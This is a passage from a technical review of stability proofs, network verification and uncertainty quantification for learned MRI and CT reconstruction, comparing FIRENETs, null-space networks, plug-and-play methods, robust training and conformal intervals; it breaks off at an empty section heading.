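(The last row assumes a 320 by 320 grid, 15 coils and fourfold acceleration, with two numbers per measurement. An entry for a competition network gives the size of the problem set, not a guarantee that a tool solved all of it.)

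Verification becomes harder when many inputs can vary, because more ReLUs are then undecided. The number of parameters is not the main obstacle, since some competition networks are larger than VarNet. The image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 problems. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, where every pixel can change, it solved 160 of 200 problems within 100 seconds each. The designers had already removed the easiest cases from that set.

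Giving a verifier more time does not always help. When researchers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 problems from six classifiers they had trained to be provably robust, it failed to finish 2,994 of them within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each. The highest failure rate for any classifier was 14%.

The work closest to medical reconstruction comes from wireless communication. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies a decoder that recovers a 32 by 32 colour photograph from a compressed, noisy radio signal. The paper bounds the average absolute pixel error on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoder is also a trained network, whereas in MRI physics determines the measurements.

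Interval propagation proved none of the properties tested on the largest version of the decoder. Linear relaxation gave an error bound of 0.10 for the smallest version (7,700 parameters) when the noise power was a thousandth of the signal power. For the largest version, the bound was above 1 at every noise level tested, so it proved nothing.

Le and colleagues then retrained the large decoder with a penalty on the product of its layer norms. The product fell from 216 to 25.5, and the error bound fell to 0.08 at the lowest noise level and 0.85 at the highest, but retraining also raised the average squared error by about 60%. They had already replaced one type of layer the verifier could not handle, with little loss of quality.

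They also improved the description of the input set. An error in the receiver's estimate of how the radio channel altered the signal rotates all 256 complex signal values by the same angle. Treating each value's change as independent allows combinations that can never occur, so they described the rotation with two shared numbers instead. The verifier then proved 192 of 350 test properties, up from 19, and each query took about a tenth of a second.

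This could matter for MRI, because a patient's rotation or a drift in one coil also affects many measurements but can be described by a few numbers. But existing proofs cover only very small movements. In one competition problem, the task is to determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera rotates by up to 0.00025 degrees either way. Covering the 10-degree range that Morshuis and colleagues tested would take 20,000 such proofs for each scan.

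Le and colleagues checked their bounds on real radios by sending ten photographs 30 times each. The largest error was 0.082 and the largest certified bound was 0.128, so the bounds held and were fairly tight. But their example input set allows each number in the signal to vary by three standard deviations, which covers 99.7% of the noise in that number. The largest decoder receives 512 numbers, and if their noise is independent, all of them stay within three standard deviations only about 25% of the time. A proof for that set would not cover most transmissions, even if the decoder usually performed just as well on them.

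### Errors in the verifier

A proof is only as reliable as the software that produced it. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Some problem sets contain hidden counterexamples to expose tools that claim false proofs. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

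Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a scanner's computer rounds every result, so an output proved to be just within the limit can exceed it on the scanner. PyRAT, one of the competing tools, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A manufacturer could also leave a margin between the proved bound and the required one.

### The specification problem

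Suppose a verifier could handle a full-size MRI network and prove that realistic noise changes no pixel by more than 0.05. The proof would show that the image is stable, but the image could still be wrong. If the network erases a large, high-contrast tumour when it reconstructs a noiseless scan, the same proof guarantees that the tumour stays erased when such noise is added.

Le and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the output with the true photograph, which they had because they sent it themselves. Developers can do the same with test scans that have a trusted reference image. For a new patient, nobody has the true image, so the verifier can only compare the reconstruction with another reconstruction.

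Even a bound on the true error may do little to ensure that lesions are reconstructed correctly. In a 320 by 320 image, an average error of 0.08 allows 8,192 pixels, about a 90 by 90 square, to change from black to white. A limit on the error in every pixel is stricter, but a faint lesion may differ from its surroundings by less than the smallest limit a verifier can prove.

Data consistency is easier to write as a formula, but it does not exclude false details in the null space.

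Doctors want a proof that the network adds no false lesion and removes no true one. No accepted formula expresses this, because such a formula would have to define a lesion in terms of pixels and describe every realistic patient. One workaround uses other networks in place of the missing definitions. In the competition, for example, an image generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, a checking network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier tests whether the two distances agree.

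For MRI, a generator could produce realistic anatomy, the forward model could turn it into measurements, and a lesion detector could check that the reconstruction shows the same lesions as the generated original. A verifier could in principle treat the whole chain as one network. The proof would cover only anatomy that the generator can produce and lesions that the detector can recognise, so it would not cover a rare tumour missing from both networks' training data. If a patient with a lesion and a patient without one can produce the same noisy measurements, no deterministic reconstruction network can preserve the correct lesion status for both. The verifier would correctly return a counterexample that retraining the network could not remove.

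## Can a method be built with stability guaranteed from the start?

Checking a finished network is hard, so some researchers design or train a network to limit its instability in advance. Several designs have a proved stability constant. A proof that the image is close to the true object always needs a further assumption about the patient. For some problems, a good network exists but no training algorithm can find it.

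### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

A neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so a stable problem always has a stable and accurate network. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) proved in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* that training may still be unable to find it.

They studied the formulas of compressed sensing, for example the search for the image with the smallest sum of absolute pixel values among those that match the measurements to within ε. The training data consist of the scanner matrix, some measurements and the correct solutions. Computers cannot store most real numbers exactly, so the algorithm receives approximations, but it may ask for as many digits as it wants. For any whole number K above 2 and any number L, there is a class of such problems with these properties:

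- **K digits:** Every problem in the class has a network that returns correct solutions for all the sample measurements. No algorithm can compute a network accurate to K digits for every problem in the class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half.
- **K − 1 digits:** An algorithm can reach this accuracy, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need.
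- **K − 2 digits:** An algorithm can reach this accuracy with only L training samples.

For example, with K = 3 and L = 1, one training sample is enough for an error of 0.1, an error of 0.01 may require an arbitrarily large amount of data, and no algorithm can guarantee an error of 0.001. The problems are well-conditioned, so these limits are not caused by faint measurements that amplify noise.

A two-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scanner measures a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightnesses of the left and right pixels, and we want the solution with the smallest |x₁| + |x₂|. If a₁ is slightly larger than a₂, all the brightness belongs in the left pixel, and if a₂ is larger, it belongs in the right. If both equal 1, any split is correct. An algorithm given a₁ = a₂ = 1 must return an answer after reading finitely many digits. It would return the same answer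 if one of the numbers differed from 1 only in a digit it had not read. But the correct solution would then be close to (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on which number was larger, and no answer is close to both. If the measurement is 0.003 instead of 1, the two solutions are about 0.004 apart, and the failure first appears in the third decimal place.

Colbrook and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment with 19 measurements of 20 unknowns. They trained a network designed for sparse problems on 8,000 samples. Its error was 0.3 on a class built for K = 1, 0.003 on one for K = 3 and 0.000003 on one for K = 6, three times the target in each case. More precise input did not help.

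These classes are mathematical constructions, and the theorem does not show that MRI scans of real patients form one. It also measures accuracy against the solution of a formula, not against a patient's anatomy. For certification, a proof that a good network exists does not show that the network a manufacturer has trained is good. Colbrook and colleagues add that when no algorithm can reach a given accuracy, it is typically impossible to check whether a particular run has failed, so nobody could trust the output even if it was right half the time.

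### FIRENETs

Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network. The object must be approximately sparse, with few wavelets needed at each scale, and the scanner must have the robust null space property, which compressed sensing also relies on for stability. The scanner condition rules out the example above, in which (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both sparse but give almost the same reading.

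The resulting network is called a FIRENET (fast iterative restarted network). The algorithm computes it from the scanner matrix and the sparsity settings, without learning from images. Each group of layers carries out steps of a standard optimisation method, which restarts at intervals to speed up convergence. Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, gives a simplified version of the guarantee. If the noise plus the object's distance from the nearest sparse image is at most about δ, then

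‖φₙ(y) − x‖ ≲ δ + e⁻ⁿ

Here φₙ is a network whose number of layers is proportional to n, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The last term falls below 0.001 at n = 7. In an earlier construction, from Colbrook, Antun and Hansen's *On the existence of stable and accurate neural networks for image reconstruction*, the corresponding term fell only as 1/n, so the same precision required n of about 1,000.

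Whether a real scanner meets the condition depends on which frequencies it measures. Colbrook and colleagues prove that a suitable random choice of frequencies meets it with high probability for images that are sparse in simple wavelets. A different sampling pattern would need its own proof.

Colbrook and colleagues also attacked a FIRENET with perturbations designed against it and at least as large as those that had ruined AUTOMAP's images, and the reconstruction stayed stable. This is a fairer test than the one sparsity-based methods faced in 2020. For the earlier construction, they tuned the search much more than they had needed to for AUTOMAP and still found no instability. They acknowledge that this search is only one form of test.

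A FIRENET is essentially compressed sensing written as a network. It has a proof of stability but lacks the knowledge of anatomy that other networks learn from images.

### Null-space networks

*Deep Null Space Learning for Inverse Problems* (2018) proposes a design that keeps the learned knowledge but confines it to what the scanner did not measure. The network has the form

f(x) = x + P U(x)

Here x is a first reconstruction by a conventional method, U is a trained network that proposes a correction, and P keeps only the part of the correction that lies in the null space. The scanner cannot detect that part, so AP = 0 and

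A f(x) = Ax + A P U(x) = Ax

The correction therefore does not change the predicted measurements. With the scanner that measures only the left pixel, P discards any change to that pixel. In single-coil MRI, P sets the correction to zero at every measured frequency.

With a null-space network, the final image is only as data-consistent as the first reconstruction. Haltmeier and Hwang (2026) point out in *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* that filtered back-projection from incomplete CT data does not reproduce the measurements. Adding a null-space network would preserve this mismatch.

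Haltmeier and Hwang also prove a form of convergence. Let B be the ideal conventional inversion for noiseless data and B_δ a stabilised version for noise of size δ. If the true object satisfies x = f(BAx), then

‖x − f(B_δ(y))‖ ≤ L ‖BAx − B_δ(y)‖

where L is the stability constant of f. Classical theory shows that the right side goes to zero as the noise does. For sufficiently smooth objects, the error shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the noise, so a hundredfold reduction in noise cuts the bound by a factor of ten.

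The condition x = f(BAx) means that the network completes the object x correctly from noiseless data. A network that copies the left pixel into the right is a null-space network, and the theorem guarantees convergence for every patient with matching pixels. The guarantee does not cover a patient with a lesion in the right pixel, however low the noise. The theorem holds for any weights, even random ones, because the weights determine which objects the guarantee covers.

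The theorem also requires L to be finite but sets no limit on it, so a small change in the measurements could still greatly change the unmeasured part. *Data-proximal null-space networks for inverse problems* (2023) makes this point and notes that when the first reconstruction is a direct inversion, all errors in the measured part come from it. The paper therefore also permits small corrections to the measured part. A preset limit controls how far these corrections can move the predicted measurements, but they may move them in the wrong direction.

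Haltmeier and Hwang compared an unrestricted network with a null-space network on a simple problem. They trained both on 100 images of striped squares and tested them on 20 images of striped squares and 20 of plain grey squares. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better.

| Method | Striped squares | Plain grey squares |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional method only | 15.5 | 23.7 |
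| Unrestricted network | 19.2 | 19.8 |
| Null-space network | 15.9 | 27.3 |

On images like those in training, the restriction roughly doubled the squared error, and the null-space network barely improved on the conventional method. On the unfamiliar images, its squared error was just over a sixth of the unrestricted network's. But the unrestricted network had higher structural similarity on both sets of images. The experiment does not fully support Haltmeier and Hwang's conclusion that data-consistent learned methods are as reliable as classical ones and give better images in practice.

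### Plug-and-play methods

A null-space network applies its learned correction once. Plug-and-play methods repeat a learned step until the image stops changing:

xₜ₊₁ = D(xₜ − sAᴴ(Axₜ − y))

The part in brackets moves the image towards the measurements. D is a denoiser, which developers can train without scanner data. D is non-expansive if it never increases the distance between two images. If D is non-expansive and the step size s is small enough, differences between two runs on the same measurements cannot grow from round to round.

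This alone does not guarantee convergence. Suppose the scanner measures only the left pixel and the denoiser D replaces the right pixel's brightness r with 1 − r. D preserves all distances, but a right pixel that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. Mixing D's output with its input in a fixed proportion stops the alternation. A standard theorem then guarantees convergence if the whole update leaves at least one image unchanged.

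A method can converge without being accurate or stable. A denoiser that changes nothing is non-expansive, and with it the right pixel simply keeps its starting value. To bound the stability constant, D must shrink all distances by at least some factor c below 1. Suppose two measurements y and y′ lead to final images x and x′. Applying the update to both gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ c‖x − x′‖ + cs‖A‖ ‖y − y′‖

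so the stability constant is at most cs‖A‖/(1 − c). With s and ‖A‖ equal to 1, this is 9 for c = 0.9 and 99 for c = 0.99. Such a denoiser can leave at most one image unchanged, so it must alter almost every clean image it receives. The final image also need not match the measurements, because D acts last.

Diffusion models alternate between similar steps, but their guarantees are weaker. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* proves that each round improves the overall fit at a fixed noise level, under assumptions that hold only near the current image. The paper states that this does not prove global convergence. It also traces some hallucinations to the denoising step, which can introduce a false detail that the measurements are too weak to correct.

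Its remedy is to run the denoising step on a slightly shifted image, then apply the resulting change to the original one. In blind comparisons of face photographs with missing parts filled in, people preferred the modified method 91.9% of the time, excluding ties. The paper tested only photographs, and these preferences do not bound the method's error.

### Learned convex penalties

Developers can also train the penalty R(x) in the regularisation formula and require it to be convex. A function is convex if its value halfway between two images is never above the average of its values at those images. A network is convex if, for example, it uses ReLUs and all its weights after the first layer are non-negative. The sum ‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x) then has no false minima where a search could get stuck. Haltmeier and Hwang note that classical theory largely applies once training has fixed the penalty.

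Stability needs slightly more, namely that λR curves upwards by at least some amount m in every direction (mathematicians call it m-strongly convex). At a minimum the slope of the sum is zero. Comparing the minima for two measurements y and y′ gives

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖y − y′‖ / √(2m)

For m = 0.02, the stability constant is at most 5 for every pair of measurements, regardless of the training images.

Convexity limits what the penalty can express. Suppose a real patient's right pixel is always black or white, never grey. A convex penalty that is zero for both black and white must be zero or less for grey, so it cannot penalize grey for being unrealistic. This may be an advantage where the scan does not show which is correct, because a grey pixel does not mislead a doctor the way a sharp false lesion would. As the noise goes to zero, with λ chosen to match, the method converges to the object with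 the lowest penalty among those that fit the measurements, which may not be the true object.

### Networks with bounded layers

The most direct approach is to limit the norm of each layer, for instance by dividing its weights by their norm after every training step. If each norm is at most 1, their product is also at most 1. Multiplying the output by 5 raises the limit to 5. The guarantee covers every possible measurement, so no verifier has to search for exceptions.

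A low limit reduces accuracy, as with the scanner that records the right pixel at a hundredth of its strength and with Le and colleagues' radio decoder. The product is also larger than the true constant, so a network held to a product of 5 may be much less responsive than the limit allows and lose accuracy for no benefit.

Layer limits can be combined with the null-space design. If the correction network U has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then f has a constant of at most 2, and the image remains consistent with the measurements. The full method's constant is at most twice that of the first reconstruction step, so it can still be large if that step amplifies noise.

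### Added noise and adversarial training

Most developers keep an ordinary network and change its training instead. The simplest technique is jittering, which adds random noise to the training measurements. Its effect can be calculated for the scanner with the faint right pixel. Suppose this pixel is black or white equally often, so its noiseless reading is 0 or 0.01, and the method may only draw a straight line from readings to brightness. With a slope of g and training noise of standard deviation σ, the average squared error is

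0.25(1 − 0.01g)² + g²σ²

The first term is smallest at g = 100, which restores the pixel exactly, and the second is smallest at g = 0. The best compromise depends on the noise:

| Training noise σ | Slope g | White appears as | Black appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Training with more noise makes the method more stable but reduces the contrast between black and white. The trade-off is optimal in this example, because 0.25 and 0.4 are the smallest possible errors for stability constants of 50 and 20.

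In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023) proved that, for linear denoising, training with a suitable amount of added noise (jittering) gives the best possible method against worst-case perturbations. They also trained U-Nets with jittering for denoising, deblurring and accelerated MRI. This made the networks considerably more robust, but outside denoising it could fall short of the best achievable robustness.

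Adversarial training replaces the random noise with the worst noise the computer can find. At each step, the computer searches for the perturbation of size ε that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to reduce that error. In the same example, suppose ε is 0.004. Readings from a black pixel are then at most 0.004, and readings from a white one are at least 0.006. A network can get a perfect score in training by showing black up to 0.004 and white from 0.006. Its output then rises by 1 between readings only 0.002 apart, so its stability constant is at least 500, five times that of direct division. This can happen because the training constrains the network only near the training examples, not in the gaps between them.

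If ε is 0.006, the two ranges overlap. A reading of 0.005 could come from either pixel, so the safest answer there is grey, and a better answer at other readings no longer improves the training score. *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, the preprint of the 2022 paper, argues similarly that adversarial training can avoid instability but at the expense of accuracy, and extends the argument to jittering. Its example is a U-Net trained on noisy data from images of ellipses. The network was quite stable, but it almost entirely washed out a detail that the training images did not contain.

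### Training for a range of noise distributions

Jittering requires developers to choose the noise in advance. van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, train for the worst noise distribution within a stated distance of the training data. The objects stay the same, while the measurements may shift by an average squared amount of up to ε. For a method with average squared error R on the training data and stability constant L, they prove that

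worst-case average squared error ≤ (√R + L√ε)²

If √R is 0.1, L is 5 and √ε is 0.01, the typical error after the shift is at most 0.15. If L is 50 instead, the bound rises to 0.6. A good method therefore needs both a low error and a low stability constant, and the bound gives the trade-off between them.

The bound covers different noise and errors in the forward model, but not patients whose anatomy differs from the training set. It also limits an average, so an individual image could be much worse. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues minimised an approximation of the worst-case error in their experiments and did not compute L for the trained networks, so those networks have no numerical certificate.

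The loss of accuracy was clearest in a test that restored blurred handwritten digits. A network trained with a very large ε gave smoother images than one trained with a tiny ε, and they were less accurate at low noise but more accurate at high noise. In another test, on signals made of 5 or 10 sine waves, a linear method trained this way kept only as many patterns as the training signals contained and suppressed the rest. This suppresses most of the noise, but also any real detail that was missing from the training data.

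They also trained two U-Nets on 3,500 images from a public set of experimental CT scans. They trained the robust network on noise-free images with small artificial perturbations, and the ordinary one on images with simulated noise equivalent to 1,000 photons per measurement. Both did about equally well at that dose, but the robust network was clearly better at 30 photons. The ordinary network had seen only one dose, so a network trained on several would be a stronger baseline.

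In the CT test, the ordinary network scored better on stability, measured as the average change in the image under small random perturbations. Van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues think this is because it turned every input into a similar blur. A standard based only on low sensitivity would have ranked the ordinary network higher, even though it was the worse network.

### Does robust training prevent false details?

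Iagaru and colleagues' objection to added noise applies to robust training in general. A stable method can still hallucinate, so robust training gives no protection against false details that the measurements cannot rule out. The method that copies the left pixel, for example, is already stable, so robust training barely changes it and it still erases the lesion.

Robust training helps when the measurements do distinguish two objects but the network overreacts to a small disturbance. Genzel and colleagues' unrolled network did this when they trained it without noise. Robust training helps only against disturbances similar in size and kind to those used in training. Too much training noise can also cause the opposite error, in which the network underreacts to a real difference. In the faint-pixel example, training with noise of 0.01 reduces the contrast between black and white from 1 to 0.2,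 although a noiseless scan distinguishes them perfectly.

### What each guarantee covers

In this literature, "convergence" can mean either that a repeated calculation settles on an image or that the image approaches the true object as the noise disappears. The table states which meaning applies.

| Method | Convergence | Stability | Data consistency | Closeness to the true object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
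| FIRENET | Calculation settles exponentially fast | Error at most proportional to δ, under its conditions | Approximate, under the same conditions | Within a constant times δ, for nearly sparse objects and a suitable scanner |
| Null-space network | Approaches the true object if the network completes it correctly | Finite constant with no set limit | Same as the first reconstruction | Only for objects the network completes correctly |
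| Plug-and-play, non-expansive denoiser mixed with its input | Calculation settles if an unchanged image exists | None in general | None | None |
| Plug-and-play, denoiser that shrinks distances | Calculation settles on one image | At most cs‖A‖/(1 − c) | None | None |
| Learned convex penalty | A suitable algorithm reaches the minimum | At most 1/√(2m), if strongly convex | Approximate, if λ suits the noise | Only if the object has the lowest penalty among those that fit |
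| Bounded layers | Does not apply (single pass) | At most the product of the norms | None | None |
| Jittering or adversarial training | None | Improves in tests, no general bound | None | None |
| Distributionally robust training | None | Penalises a large constant but sets no limit | None | Bound on average error, if L is known |

A manufacturer can establish most entries in the stability column before scanning any patients, because they depend only on the design and the weights. It can't do the same for the closeness column. The FIRENET bound, for example, depends on how far the patient's true image is from a sparse one, which nobody can calculate without already having the true image.

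## Can each image come with a valid statement of its error?

Developers cannot calculate the error in a new patient's image without the true image, but they can estimate how large it may be from errors measured on earlier scans. Each reconstruction then comes with its own statement, for example that a pixel's true brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Current methods can make such statements correct at a chosen average rate for patients like those in the earlier scans, but cannot guarantee that rate for every kind of patient or lesion.

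### An interval for every pixel

Conformal prediction takes a model's rough estimate of its own uncertainty and adjusts it until it is right often enough on cases with known answers. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, used a close relative of this method on images. For fastMRI knee scans at fourfold acceleration, they worked as follows:

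1. They trained a U-Net on 27,993 image slices to produce a reconstruction and a rough interval around each pixel.
2. They ran it on a calibration set of 3,474 other slices, for which they had the full scans.
3. They multiplied the width of every interval by the same factor λ and counted the share of pixels whose true values fell outside.
4. They chose the smallest λ for which this share, plus a safety margin, stayed within a limit α.

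The best rough intervals came from quantile regression, in which the network learns the 5th and 95th percentiles of each pixel's brightness. Training penalises the upper limit 19 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high by the same amount, so about 5% of true values end up above it.

The simplest valid safety margin is

√(log(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of calibration images and δ is the accepted risk of having drawn an unrepresentative calibration set. With δ = 0.1 and 3,474 images, the margin is 1.8 percentage points, so a limit of 10% allows 8.2% of calibration pixels to fall outside. With 100 images the margin alone is 10.7 points, and no λ would pass. (Angelopoulos and colleagues used tighter margins in their experiments.)

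The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the average share of pixels outside their intervals in new images is at most α. Angelopoulos and colleagues set both α and δ to 10%, and the intervals met the limit on separate knee slices. Because the limit applies to an average, ten images would meet it even if nine had 5% of pixels outside their intervals and one had 55%.

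In one of Angelopoulos and colleagues' knee images, the intervals were wide over a false structure, as a doctor would hope, but the guarantee does not require this. They acknowledge that intervals can satisfy the guarantee while systematically missing the hardest pixels, so they also compared the miss rates of narrow and wide intervals. *QUTCC* (2025) reports narrower, and so more informative, intervals than earlier methods of this kind, but each interval still describes only one pixel.

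### How a lesion can fall outside its intervals

In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, a 10% limit allows 10,240 of the 102,400 pixels to lie outside their intervals. The network could erase a 50-pixel lesion, give a narrow interval around the wrong value at every one of those pixels, and use less than 0.5% of this allowance.

Setting the limit α below the lesion's share of the image would require about 4.8 million calibration images with the simple margin above. Even then, the limit would apply only to the average over patients. If 1 patient in 100 has such a lesion, missing all of these lesions would add only 0.0005% to the average.

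The two-pixel scanner shows the same problem. A method that copies the left pixel into the right and reports zero-width intervals gets one of the two pixels wrong in 1 patient in 100. On average, 0.5% of pixels fall outside their intervals, which is well within the limit, yet the method reports complete certainty every time it erases a lesion.

### New scanners and new patients

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration cases and the new case does not depend on their order. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that the new case should come from the same distribution as the calibration set, and that violations are common. In brain imaging, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists different magnet strengths, manufacturers' own scan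 sequences and changes in the patient population among the causes. A worst-case perturbation also breaks exchangeability, because the calibration scans contain no such perturbations.

The way developers divide their data also affects whether the error intervals are valid. Angelopoulos and colleagues selected slices at random. If slices from the same knee were in both the training and calibration sets, the calibration errors would be smaller than the errors for a new patient, and the intervals would be too narrow.

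A change in the mix of patients can lower coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value), even on the same scanner. Suppose the intervals for some measurement contain the true value for 95% of healthy patients but only 45% of patients with a tumour. Coverage is 90% if a tenth of patients have tumours, but 70% at a cancer clinic where half do. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found this kind of failure when it changed the mix of diagnoses in a test set.

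Coverage can fall much further. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), models of kidney disease risk with a 90% coverage target reached only 22 to 25% on patients from a different source. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports coverage of 12% to 100% on shifted data against the same target, compared with 83.6% to 99.9% on the original data. Neither paper concerns images, so we cannot use these figures to predict how an MRI network would perform, but they show that good results at one site are weak evidence of good results at another.

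Developers can partly correct for a known shift. If a type of scan is twice as common at the new hospital, they can count each calibration scan of that type twice. They can also calibrate separately for each patient group. Both remedies need calibration cases of the right kind, so neither works for a disease that the calibration set lacks.

### An interval for a diagnosis score

*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) points out that intervals around pixel values do not directly measure how reconstruction errors affect a later task, such as classifying the image. Task-based methods instead put the interval around the task's result.

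For example, a hospital could take 99 knee patients with full scans and use a program to score each patient's full and accelerated images for signs of a torn meniscus. The hospital then sorts the 99 absolute differences between the two scores. Suppose the 90th smallest is 0.15. If a new patient is exchangeable with the 99, that patient's difference is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is at most 0.15 with probability at least 90%. An accelerated image that scores 0.4 then gets the interval 0.25 to 0.55. If the program reports a tear above 0.5, the doctor knows that the accelerated scan is inconclusive, because the interval includes scores on both sides of that threshold.

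This is much closer to what a doctor needs than 102,400 separate intervals. But the interval describes the score the program would have given the full scan, and the program could be wrong about the full scan too. The guarantee also still holds only on average. If fewer than 1 patient in 10 has a tear, the 90% interval could be wrong for every patient who has one.

Adding more findings weakens the combined guarantee. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) uses the standard rule that the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. Five intervals at 90% each are therefore guaranteed to be correct together only at least 50% of the time. The minimax method constructs intervals for several targets jointly. Task-based methods can also need labelled data, which many imaging problems lack, as *QUTCC* points out.

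### Testing whether a structure is real

A doctor may want to know whether one suspicious spot is real. Repetti, Pereyra and Wiaux (2018) test this by assuming the spot is absent and looking for an image without it that is still plausible given the scan (*Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems via Convex Optimization*).

Their method compares two sets of images. One is a credible region, which has a probability of at least 1 − α given the measurements and the prior. It contains every image that matches the measurements to within the noise and whose penalty exceeds that of the most probable image by no more than

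N + √(16 N log(3/α))

where N is the number of pixels. For 256 by 256 pixels and α = 0.01, this allows about 1.04 extra units of penalty per pixel. The formula makes the region somewhat too large, but it avoids the slow work of drawing thousands of sample images. The other set contains images without the structure, in which the suspicious pixels look like a continuation of their surroundings.

The computer moves back and forth between the two sets, each time to the nearest image in the other. If the sets do not meet, the images without the structure have a combined probability of at most α, and the test confirms the structure. If they meet, the computer produces a counterexample, an image that fits the data but lacks the structure.

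Repetti and colleagues tested a small bright source in a simulated radio telescope image. With half as many measurements as pixels, the gap between the sets was 2.5% of the source's intensity, which they treated as zero because of numerical approximations, so the test did not confirm the source. With as many measurements as pixels, the gap was 18.8%, and the test confirmed the source at the 1% level.

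An unconfirmed structure may still be real, because the sets can intersect even when its absence is very improbable. On the two-pixel scanner, the test could never confirm a dark right pixel, because (0.8, 0.8) fits the reading equally well. The test should not confirm any detail in the null space, whether or not the detail is real.

The probabilities depend on how accurate the prior is, and the method requires a convex penalty, so it does not apply directly to an ordinary network. Two papers add learned components. *Scalable Bayesian uncertainty quantification with data-driven priors for radio interferometric imaging* (2023) uses a learned convex penalty, paints over the structure and checks whether the altered image leaves the credible region. *A Plug-and-Play Method with Inpainting Network for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging* (2023) uses a trained network to do the painting.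 In all these versions, someone has to select the structure to test, and they cannot select a tumour that has been erased from the image.

### The spread of a diffusion model's images

The spread of a diffusion model's images of one scan would be a valid measure of error if the model drew images in exact proportion to their probability given the measurements, a distribution called the posterior. But the model's information about the patient population comes only from its training data, so even an ideal sampler would show a lesion in the unmeasured pixel too rarely at a clinic where such lesions are more common than in that data. Practical samplers also use approximations. One that always returns the most common answer never shows the lesion, and its images have no spread.

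In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) directly measured the coverage of five imaging methods. They blurred a known photograph, added noise, used each method to compute a region that should contain the original with a given probability, and checked whether it did. They repeated this 2,500 times per method. The table shows how often the region contained the original.

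| Method | Target 80% | Target 90% | Target 95% | Target 99% | Image quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random field | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7 |
| Learned convex penalty | 91.2% | 91.7% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 32.0 |
| Plug-and-play sampling | 89.6% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 93.1% | 33.0 |
| DDRM, a diffusion method | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 43.0 |

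The diffusion method produced by far the most accurate images, but its probabilities were among the least trustworthy. Thong and colleagues consider total variation more reliable for quantifying uncertainty because its regions are conservative.

The stated probabilities were certainly wrong, but a spread only slightly too narrow could have produced the zeros. A colour photograph of 96 by 96 pixels contains 27,648 numbers, and if their errors were independent, the total error would hardly vary from one trial to the next. A region 2% too small would then contain the truth about 0.1% of the time instead of 95%. The images were also small photographs, not medical scans.

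*Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five diffusion methods on MRI and CT. It scored each method by how far its images departed from the posterior implied by the forward model and the diffusion model, so lower scores are better. In CT with 20 views, the method with the best image quality (31.5 dB) scored 2,212, while one with 28.2 dB scored 11. In MRI, one method was best on both measures, so accuracy and a faithful spread do not always conflict. Each result comes from 50 reconstructions of a single target image. The score also assumes that the diffusion model's prior is correct, so a method can score well even if it never shows a disease that was absent from the training data.

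A coverage test can also be too lenient. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of regions that should contain the truth half the time. They contain it 70% of the time for one kind of scan and 30% for another, so the average is exactly 50%. Even a method that ignores the scan and returns images of random patients can pass some coverage tests.

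Their remedy is a training penalty that uses different test regions for different scans. In the example, suppose a second choice of regions gives 60% and 40%. Using the original regions for one kind of scan and the new ones for the other gives an average of (70 + 40)/2 = 55%, which exposes the error. On three imaging problems, including accelerated MRI, this was the only penalty they tested that brought the samples into the range expected of a calibrated model every time. It hardly changed image quality. However, the MRI measurements were noise-free, and the proof that the penalty vanishes only at the true posterior does not guarantee that training reaches it.

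Diffusion models are not always overconfident. In *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone* (2026), 90% intervals contained the true value 88.6 to 93.5% of the time. But each interval covered a single quantity in a power grid, which is much easier than covering a whole image.

### Checks while the scanner is in use

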